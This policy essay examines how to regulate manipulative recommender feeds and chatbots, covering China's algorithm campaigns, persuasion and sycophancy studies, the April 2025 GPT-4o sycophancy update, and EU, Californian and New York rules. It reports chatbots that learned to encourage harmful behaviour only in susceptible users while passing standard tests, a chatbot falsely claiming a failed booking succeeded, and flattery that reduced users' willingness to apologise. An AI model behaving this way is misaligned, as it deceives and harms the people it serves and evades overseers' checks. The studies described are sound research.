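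Zhang, Yan and Zhang (2024), in *如何实现“黑箱”下的算法治理？*, propose a check that doesn't depend on filings. They tracked recommendations from the user's side and showed that differences between results can be measured. They suggest that regulators run such tests on many platforms at once. These tests resemble the audits Cen and Shah propose, and either a ministry or an independent university could run them.

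### The campaign against "information cocoons"

Chinese regulators often enforce rules through campaigns in which companies check themselves for listed problems by a deadline. The CAC ran one on algorithms in 2022, soon after the provisions took effect. A larger one ran from 12 November 2024 to 14 February 2025. TechNode's *Chinese authorities issue notice to regulate online platform algorithms* (2024) lists its targets, including manipulated trending lists, price discrimination against loyal customers, and repetitive recommendations that create "information cocoons" (feeds that narrow what a person sees).

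The campaign gave companies a checklist for addressing information cocoons and addiction together, according to Cai's *“清朗行动”视角下的算法合规路径与实务参考*, a guide from the law firm Guantao. It told each company to examine how users choose interests, how the company manages tags, whether its measures against addiction work and how well it protects personal data. Many of the European risk reports list safeguards, which is less demanding than checking whether they work.

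Several platforms added user controls. Dou (2025), in *Douyin, Xiaohongshu, Other Platforms Tweak Algorithms as China Cracks Down*, reports that Douyin, China's TikTok, let users review what they had recently watched and adjust their preferences. Xiaohongshu, a social shopping app, added an "Explore More" button. But a CAC official said that some features were ineffective, that recommended content was often poor and that feeds still fell short of public expectations.

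Some of the changes may have suited the companies anyway. According to Li, Lei and Zhou in *今天,我们需要什么样的互联网算法*, Douyin's president told a forum organised by the CAC in March 2025 that users soon tire of a feed with only one kind of content, and that the company had given its recommender more than 100 objectives to avoid this. More variety doesn't stop a recommender from shifting tastes, because a varied feed can still include one item more often than a user would otherwise have seen it.

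The largest enforcement figures concern content. In *以网络生态治理更好服务国家造福人民*, an article in the Communist Party journal *Qiushi*, CAC head Zhuang (2026) reports more than 60 campaigns between 2021 and 2025. Officials and platforms removed 828 million items, or about 450,000 a day, and acted against 170 million accounts. More than 1,300 generative AI services have completed their filings. Zhuang doesn't say how many recommenders regulators ordered companies to change or how many companies they fined under the 2022 provisions, so these totals provide little information about enforcement against addictive or manipulative ranking.

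In 2026, a drive to label short videos led platforms to remove more than 520,000 staged or otherwise non-compliant videos and punish 68,000 accounts, according to China Daily's *短视频内容标注 content labeling for short videos*. In September, the CAC published draft rules that would restrict algorithms designed to draw minors in, as Caixin's *未成年人用网拟定新规* (2026) reports, and would ban virtual companions for them. On 1 December, Zhuang still listed information cocoons and induced addiction among current problems.

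### Did people use the off switch?

Douyin, Baidu, Taobao and WeChat all let users turn off recommendation algorithms within weeks of the provisions taking effect, according to TechNode's *Recommendation algorithms for Chinese apps can now be turned off* (2022). But users often had to search through privacy or advertising settings to find the option, according to Ji's newspaper column *早该如此* (2022). The column also describes a law student who sued a social platform because it let users turn off personalised advertising for only six months, then restored it automatically. A Shanghai court held that the platform needed express consent and couldn't set an expiry date on a refusal. Meta lost a case in Amsterdam over a similar practice.

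Neither the platforms nor the CAC has published good figures on how many people use the switch. Pandaily's *Some Chinese Apps Allow Users to Easily Close “Personalize Recommendations”* cites a Peking University survey in which 70 per cent of respondents feared that algorithms would illegally collect their preferences, but this figure doesn't show how many people turned personalisation off. *How Different Information Nudges Influence Users to Disable Douyin’s Personalized Recommendation Algorithm* (Gao, Lyu and Meng, 2025) describes a planned trial with 1,200 users. Two groups would learn about possible benefits of switching off, a third would read unrelated text, and screenshots would show who used the switch and who later turned personalisation back on. The trial's public record contains no results.

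A small experiment suggests that switching off personalisation can reduce app use. *A Field Experiment on Douyin Usage* (Gao et al., 2022) planned three groups of 75 people. For four weeks, one group used Douyin logged out so that it couldn't personalise their videos, another stopped using the app, and the third carried on as usual. *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022) reports that people who had gone without personalisation used Douyin less afterwards, felt more efficient at work or study and viewed the app more negatively. Those who had given up the app returned to their old level of use and reported worse mental health.

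It isn't clear that the first group's habits changed. After four weeks without data, Douyin may simply have recommended less appealing videos when they logged back in. The researchers' plan for a second experiment includes a question about this. People who log out also lose access to their accounts, not just personalisation.

The experiment found no change in opinion polarization, but it could easily have missed one. With 75 people in each group, a simple comparison has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of about 0.46 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. Gauthier and colleagues found a shift in opinion of 0.12 standard deviations on X.

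Turning off personalisation also has drawbacks for users. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Personalized Content Recommendation Close on Continuous Use Intention*, followed 53 experienced social media users for three days after they turned it off. The users found the content worse and more repetitive, felt anxious and worn out, and were less willing to keep using the app. Three days is too short to show whether these effects last or fade as users adjust. Wang and colleagues recommend offering several levels of personalisation instead of a single on/off switch, much as Reviglio and Fabbri do.

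Evidence about the feeds themselves is also limited. *News Diversity Under Algorithms* (2025) used automated accounts on Douyin and found that personalised news covered a wider range of categories than chance would produce, and that the algorithm contributed more to this than the simulated users' choices did. This casts doubt on the idea that personalisation always narrows a feed, but the study measured categories of news, and a feed can cover politics, sport and business while presenting one view of each. No published study compares feeds before and after the campaign to show whether it widened them.

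### Steering by the state

Weibo, a microblogging platform, provides the clearest evidence that ranking now serves official aims. Its chief executive told the CAC's forum that 96 per cent of the current-affairs topics on its trending list in 2024 came from media outlets. Outlets can give their posts labels such as "themed publicity" or "official response", and Weibo uses these labels to give original posts extra weight in recommendations. The number of media-hosted topics in the top ten rose by 90 per cent in the second half of the year. Because Article 13 restricts news to sources within a scope set by the state, the extra weight promotes approved outlets.

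Weibo reported these figures to its regulator, and they measure what it promoted, not whether readers changed their minds. News outlets would also start many trending topics without Weibo's promotion.

Such promotion could still change preferences, as the temporary promotion of item B did in the ten-round example. If B carried an official message, the system would keep recommending it even if the platform removed the extra weight after three showings, because the logs would now show what looks like genuine interest in B.

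The off switch offers little protection against this. It stops a platform from using someone's personal characteristics, but Article 11 still governs the front page and trending lists that everyone sees. *Great Disappearance Acts Generative Search and Shadow Banning* (2026) similarly notes that people who opt out still get a general algorithm that discourages copyright-infringing content.

The government defends this power openly. Zhuang argues that a clean online environment is a public good, and that a polluted one would damage mainstream values, corrupt social morals and weaken the consensus behind national development. He says some platforms still put traffic ahead of responsibility, and repeats Xi Jinping's warning that if the Party cannot pass the test of the internet, it cannot pass the test of governing for the long term. Beijing Review, a state magazine, adds that platforms take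 advantage of having more information and market power than the people who depend on them.

Much of this criticism of platforms is sound. No ranking is neutral, and a company that maximises engagement also steers people, for its own profit and without asking them. A government could claim a better reason for steering, especially with children.

But that argument supports limits on companies much better than it supports promoting official opinions. A user can leave a platform or sue it, as the law student did, but switching platforms doesn't help when the duty covers all of them. If the aim includes keeping a party in power, someone who turns against its policies after informed reflection counts as a problem to correct. Promoting official opinions could also weaken the public's ability to object to the promotion, just as Alice's assistant weakened her ability to object to its influence.

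### Separating protection from direction

Viewpoint-neutral rules would remove the most obvious danger. A government could adopt Article 17's off switch and Article 8's ban on addictive models without Articles 6 and 11, because neither the off switch nor the ban requires a platform to favour an opinion. California's SB 976 takes this approach.

A rule about variety or health is harder to keep neutral. A regulator that requires a varied feed must decide which categories count, and could treat five official newspapers as five sources. A rule about fasting videos has to name a subject, but it can rest on evidence of injury and apply equally to videos for and against fasting. A requirement to promote "positive energy" has no comparable test, so officials can decide that anything they dislike lacks it.

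The regulator's independence matters too. Zhuang, who runs the CAC, is also a deputy head of the Party's propaganda department, so the person responsible for protecting users from manipulation also helps direct political persuasion. An independent regulator would need secure terms of office, its own budget and no role in government publicity. The EU only partly meets this standard, because the European Commission enforces the Digital Services Act against the largest platforms while pursuing a political programme.

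Courts can check a regulator only if someone can bring a case against it. The Shanghai ruling protected a user from a company, but the 2022 provisions include no procedure for challenging an order to promote something. Article 30 lets anyone complain about violations, but complaints go to the CAC and other departments that enforce the rules. General administrative law may allow a challenge, though a platform that needs the regulator's goodwill has little reason to bring one. Users should therefore be able to sue as well, and a court should be able to cancel an order that favours a viewpoint.

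They would have to know about the order before they could sue. A law could require the regulator to publish every instruction to promote or demote particular content, and require platforms to label posts they promote at an official's request. It could also extend the off switch to those promotions. Emergency warnings would need an exception. The law should limit it to a short period and to immediate dangers such as floods, because a government could otherwise call any message urgent.

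## Rules for chatbots and AI companions

Rules on feeds are designed for companies that select from material other people have made, but a chatbot writes its own. The recommender that Hou and colleagues trained could only use existing films to lead a science-fiction fan to comedy. A chatbot could write each step for one person, read the reply and change its approach within seconds.

Negreiro and Anaç (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service, describe AI companions such as Replika and Character.AI as chatbots designed for personalised, emotionally engaging interactions. People often use general assistants for the same purpose. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) reports a YouGov survey in which 14 per cent of French 11- and 12-year-olds who use generative AI said they confide in it.

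Chatbot companies' commercial incentives may come to resemble those of social media companies. OpenAI decided in January 2026 to put advertising in ChatGPT, which more than 100 million Europeans use. Goutbeek (2026), a fellow at the European Policy Centre, argues that advertising gives chatbot companies the incentives that degraded social media, and that the risks are much harder for users and regulators to detect. Researchers can collect the posts in a social media feed, but usually only the user and the company see a chatbot conversation.

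### How persuasive chatbots are

The largest experiments measured political opinions. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them on one of 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. Talking with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 points further than reading a 200-word message it had written, a 41 per cent larger effect. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the conversation's effect remained.

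Tailoring the argument to the person added less than one point, whichever method the researchers used. Instructing the model to supply facts and evidence worked better, raising the average effect from 8.34 to 10.60 points. The researchers also increased persuasion by generating at least 12 replies at each turn and sending the one that a second model, trained on earlier conversations, predicted would be most persuasive. However, the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

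A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared chatbots with skilled people, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and prepared in advance, but the AI systems still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did (95 per cent confidence interval 3.1 to 6.1). In a separate test, AI raised more than three times as much money for Save the Children as professional canvassers did.

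The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it gives. Debaters took 95 seconds to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost immediately. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it lost its advantage over debaters who had practised against it. A regulator could impose a similar limit on political conversations, and the results suggest this would reduce the persuasive effect by about 30 per cent. But the limit would also make chatbots worse at explaining anything complicated.

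These experiments show what a chatbot can do when told to persuade, but most people's chatbots don't normally operate that way. The experiments also don't show that the changes were unwanted. The European Commission's account of lawful persuasion depends on accurate information that people can weigh, so the fall in accuracy and the pace of the claims both matter. When told to use information, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and few people could check that many in nine minutes.

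### Flattery, and why users reward it

A chatbot can also influence people without being instructed to, by agreeing with them. Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. The models were also given 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models said the writer was not in the wrong in 51 per cent of cases.

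In the more realistic of two experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a non-flattering model. After eight rounds, those who had used the flattering model rated themselves as more in the right than the others did, by about one point on a seven-point scale (0.81 to 1.26). They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by about half a point (0.22 to 0.75). The flattering model was less likely to mention the other person's perspective.

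Participants rated the flattering answers 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. A company that trains on such ratings would reward the answers that made people less willing to apologise. The experiment measured intentions immediately after one conversation, so nobody knows whether participants later treated their friends differently. But many such conversations would resemble what happened to Alice, whose assistant soothed her into eating badly.

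Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a company trains a model directly on users' approval. They repeatedly retrained a small safety-trained model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Some of these users asked a therapy chatbot about urges such as taking drugs and rewarded it for encouraging them. Within a few rounds, the model learned to do so.

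The researchers then made only 2 per cent of the therapy users susceptible. The model learned to recognise them from cues about their character and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. An auditor who read 100 randomly chosen conversations would have about a 13 per cent chance of seeing no susceptible user. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity found no difference between this model and the original.

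The obvious remedies worked poorly. Adding safety examples to the training data improved scores on the standard tests but barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when these examples made up three-quarters of the data. Williams and colleagues also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the data. In a booking task, this stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that a failed booking had succeeded, but the chatbot learned instead to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect.

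All of these users were simulated, and the researchers designed some of them to reward bad advice, so the experiment doesn't measure how common such users are. But it shows that average results can look normal while a minority of users receives dangerous advice, so a regulator needs to test a chatbot with the kinds of users it was trained on.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI encountered a milder version of this problem with real users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as flattering people and also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions".

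OpenAI trains its models by scoring their answers on several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also found that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the sycophancy worse.

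OpenAI's checks failed to stop the release. Its automated tests looked good, and a small trial suggested that users liked the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' reactions. It changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours. A forum post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), reproduces OpenAI's explanation that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

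OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user trials look good. It also planned an optional trial phase for users who want to give direct feedback.

OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the flattery was conspicuous. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gives the number of people using ChatGPT each week at the time as 500 million. If only 2 per cent of them had received harmful flattery, as in the simulation, that would have been ten million people, but the other 98 per cent would have had no reason to complain. No law forced OpenAI to withdraw the update or explain it, and the company didn't report whether the flattery had a lasting effect on anyone.

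### "Harmful manipulation" in the EU's code of practice

Negreiro and Anaç note that the EU has no law specifically about AI companions, although the AI Act, the Digital Services Act and data protection law may all apply. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. It requires every signatory with such a model to assess four specific risks, including harmful manipulation.

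The code defines this as strategically distorting people's behaviour or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting aimed at large populations or important decision-makers. Because the definition includes beliefs, it comes closer to preference change than Article 5 of the AI Act, which concerns only behaviour. However, its emphasis on large populations and decision-makers makes it a poor fit for one lonely person who grows dependent on a chatbot. That harm may fall under the wider duty to consider risks to public health, which includes mental health according to Tech Policy Press' *EU's Role in Teen AI Safety*.

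A signatory to the code must decide in advance how much risk it will accept, test the model, add safeguards and send the AI Office a report before release. It must then monitor the model and report serious incidents. The AI Office can establish a breach by showing that a company skipped or mishandled these steps, without having to find a user who was manipulated. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's underlying duties with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, but the Act's duties still apply to it.

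The code's biggest gap is its focus on the most capable models. The AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Hackenburg and colleagues tested a model trained with about a thirteenth of that amount. Using a second model to select its most persuasive replies raised its effect from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the version of GPT-4o available in August 2024. A campaign or a companion app could use the same method with a model well below the threshold.

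### The KIDS Act and artificial friends

The Commission's proposed KIDS Act would cover chatbots of any size that minors can access. When presenting it in September 2026, commissioner Henna Virkkunen said chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*. Parliament and the Council have not yet adopted it.

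Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, explains Article 14, which applies the same duties to companions and general conversational chatbots. Providers would have to:

- avoid features and behaviour that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies"
- stop reusing information from a minor's earlier conversations by default, except where safety requires it
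- assess risks before release and monitor them afterwards, although small firms are exempt from the monitoring

A social network or game could not activate a chatbot automatically or display it prominently to minors.

Rules that cover both AI companions and other chatbots avoid a difficult distinction. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) concluded that the distinction between companions and other chatbots that people use for companionship isn't meaningful for policy, because the risks come from the same technology and design features.

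It is harder to tell when attachment becomes dependency. Roeingh describes a companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, tells the child it missed them and promises to always be there. Each message looks harmless, as each recommendation in a rabbit hole does, but over several months the child may come to rely more on the chatbot and less on other people. An authority would only have to show that the design was likely to cause this. Providers would still need some way to predict it, and the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently.

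A workable test would check whether a chatbot does specific things, such as expressing hurt when a child leaves or discouraging the child from seeing friends. Companies could also test these behaviours in randomised trials with adults and measure whether people stay longer than they had planned. Such trials would give only indirect evidence about children, but it would be hard to justify exposing children to a design suspected of causing dependency.

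Under the memory rule, a chatbot may give careless advice to a child who mentioned suicidal thoughts the day before, because it has no record of them. The safety exception deals with this, but the company must then keep and examine conversations to know when the exception applies. The evidence for restricting memory mostly concerns attachment and flattery. Personalisation did little to increase political persuasion, so deleting a child's details probably wouldn't make a chatbot much less persuasive.

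Roeingh also points out that Article 14 doesn't expressly address training, although training can produce the agreeable behaviour that makes a chatbot feel like a friend. A provider could remove the affectionate phrases and still reward its model for users' approval. The experiment by Williams and colleagues makes this omission seem serious.

Galissaire notes that the Commission proposed a clear minimum age for social media but took a different approach to chatbots. In 2025 a committee of the European Parliament had proposed a minimum age of 16 for AI companions, unless parents agreed otherwise. Under the KIDS Act, chatbot providers would instead have to establish whether users are minors, and Euractiv reports that they could infer this from behaviour or bank card details. Conversations contain many clues about age, but using them raises the same profiling problem as age checks on feeds.

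LaCasse reports in *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act* that the largest providers would have to submit compliance plans and have new products independently audited. The Commission would aim to finish investigations within 90 days, much faster than in the TikTok case, although a company can still appeal. Fines could reach 6 per cent of worldwide revenue.

### California and New York

California's SB 243, which has applied since 1 January 2026, focuses on disclosure and suicide prevention. An operator must tell users they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. It must also have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, including referrals to crisis services. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses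 or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

A missing reminder is easy to prove, but reminding users that they are talking to a program probably does little about flattery. SB 243 doesn't require the program to disagree with users, who can enjoy its agreement even when they know it comes from a program. In their other experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied whether the answers sounded human or machine-like, and flattery had its effect either way.

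New York has gone further with two laws. The first, in force since November 2025, requires companions to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts and to remind users of all ages that they aren't talking to a human. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the second, S9051B, on 28 October 2026. It restricts twelve categories of features for users under 18, according to *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026). These include simulated emotions, flattery, personal opinions and the use of something a child confided the day before. *New York bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Hochul as saying that no company should sell children chatbots "pretending to be their friend or more".

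A rule that lists prohibited features is easier to enforce than one that depends on whether a chatbot is likely to cause dependency. If a chatbot tells a 14-year-old that it will be sad when she logs off, the transcript is enough to show a violation. Flattery is harder to define, because a good teacher also praises pupils. Regulators could compare a chatbot's rate of agreement with that of people answering the same questions, as Cheng and colleagues did, rather than judge individual compliments.

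Brinsa notes that the New York law can apply to general assistants and that every user gets the version for children until the company establishes that they are an adult. This protects minors who lie about their age, but adults who want a companion will have to give up some privacy. Companions may help some of these adults. Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys, in *Ethical and Legal complexities of regulating companion chatbots*, cite reported benefits for loneliness and mental health alongside recent suicides allegedly linked to such systems.

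Critics think legislators are copying rules that didn't work for social media. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety and argues against age verification, content restrictions and blanket bans. *Bans on AI Companions Hurt the Kids They Aim to Protect* (ITIF, 2025) argues that bans would stop young people from using chatbots for legitimate purposes. Both favor better parental controls instead.

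The objection to blanket bans is reasonable, since a chatbot can help with homework without telling users it misses them. But parental controls are a weak alternative. In the French survey, 40 per cent of 11- and 12-year-olds said they used general-purpose AI at least weekly, while parents put the figure at 26 per cent. Parents who don't know their child uses a chatbot won't set limits on it, and few families used the equivalent controls on social media.

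The SAFE KIDS Act, a US federal bill unrelated to the EU proposal, would prohibit chatbots from mimicking emotions to isolate children or foster unhealthy attachments, according to Senator Schiff's office (2026).

### China's approach to humanlike AI

China's internet regulator, the CAC, published draft measures on AI that imitates human personality and emotional interaction in December 2025. The draft covered adults as well as children and prohibited providers from making addiction, psychological control or the replacement of social contact a design goal. Providers would have had to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, let them leave easily, and get a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to a minor. The CAC's later draft on minors would go further by banning virtual companions.

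The December draft also required providers to assess users' emotions and dependence and to intervene in extreme cases. This could help people whom a fixed reminder would miss. But a system that can detect dependence can also detect when someone is easiest to influence, so a law of this kind should forbid companies to use the assessments for anything other than these interventions. The draft required chatbots to respect official values too, so Chinese users also face the problem described in the previous section. It is more intimate here because a trusted companion could present the official view as personal advice, while a trending list shows everyone the same message.

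### What companies promise

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published commitments relevant to manipulation. Such commitments can cover training, which most of the laws do not, and a company can revise them as soon as it finds a new problem.

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, has listed human agency among its five main values since October 2026. An earlier version already discouraged sycophancy, but OpenAI still released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because no release test checked for sycophancy. OpenAI then introduced such tests, which make its commitment to human agency more credible, though the company still designs the tests and decides whether a result is bad enough to stop a launch.

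Anthropic's constitution, a document it uses to train its Claude models, says that Claude should avoid flattery and should not encourage reliance that a person wouldn't endorse on reflection. It also treats influence that Claude would not be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign. These standards resemble the tests of meta-preferences and covertness described at the start and have the same weakness, since a long series of conversations may change what the person would endorse. Anthropic publishes sycophancy test results when it releases new models, but short tests can't detect a change that takes months.

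Since September 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has included a threshold, called a "critical capability level", for models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. The company tests for this level and promises a safety review before releasing a model that reaches it. Because the threshold targets misuse of powerful models, it would probably not cover a companion that makes a few thousand people dependent while working as its developer intended.

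In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked under its safety framework and left it to the Model Spec and usage policies. A company can therefore weaken a commitment as easily as it made it, and there is usually no fixed penalty for breaking one. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can treat a false public promise as a deceptive practice, which gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague. The EU's code offers a better model because the AI Office can examine whether a signatory follows the safety framework it wrote.

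### Which rules for feeds carry over

| Rule written for feeds | How well it fits a chatbot |
|---|---|
| Article 5 of the AI Act | Applies directly, and transcripts may show the technique. Significant harm is still necessary. |
| Risk assessments under the Digital Services Act | Fit well, but only for very large services within the Act's scope |
| A feed without profiling | The nearest equivalent is a chat without memory, which would still allow flattery and persuasion |
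| Off switches for autoplay and endless scrolling | Of little use, because a conversation already waits for the user's reply |
| Comparison with a chronological feed | No equivalent exists, but auditors can compare a chatbot's answers with people's |
| California's SB 976 on feeds for minors | Doesn't fit, because it covers media that users generate or share |
| Long-term control groups | Fit well if some users keep an older model, or one not trained on user ratings |

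The Digital Services Act's duties may be the most useful of these. The campaign group CCDH (2026) wants the EU to designate large standalone chatbots as very large search engines, and to add chatbots as a separate category when it reviews the law in 2027. The Commission's designation of ChatGPT partly meets the first demand. A separate category would fit companions better, because a companion that never searches the web isn't a search engine. It would also need a lower size threshold, since a companion with two million devoted users could do more harm than a search engine with 45 million.

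Article 5 of the AI Act may need less change than consumer groups suggest. BEUC's *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026) asks that the Act recognise psychological damage from dependency even without physical harm. The Commission's guidelines already do this, so the main obstacles are that the harm must be significant and that loneliness is not a listed vulnerability.

Section 230 is less of an obstacle to American lawsuits over chatbots than to those over feeds, because a chatbot's developer will struggle to claim its protection for words the developer's own system wrote. The free speech defence is unsettled. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage, to treat Character.AI's output as protected speech in a suit by the mother of a 14-year-old who had died by suicide. The parties later settled, so no appeals court resolved the question.

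Regulators will also need different evidence for chatbots than for feeds. An outsider can study a feed with test accounts, but a chatbot that treats 2 per cent of people differently may behave well with every test account. The company has the real conversations, but a regulator who read them would invade the privacy of people who thought they were confiding in a machine. The regulator could instead require the company to search the conversations itself, supervised by an independent auditor, and to report how its chatbot treats the users who depend on it most.
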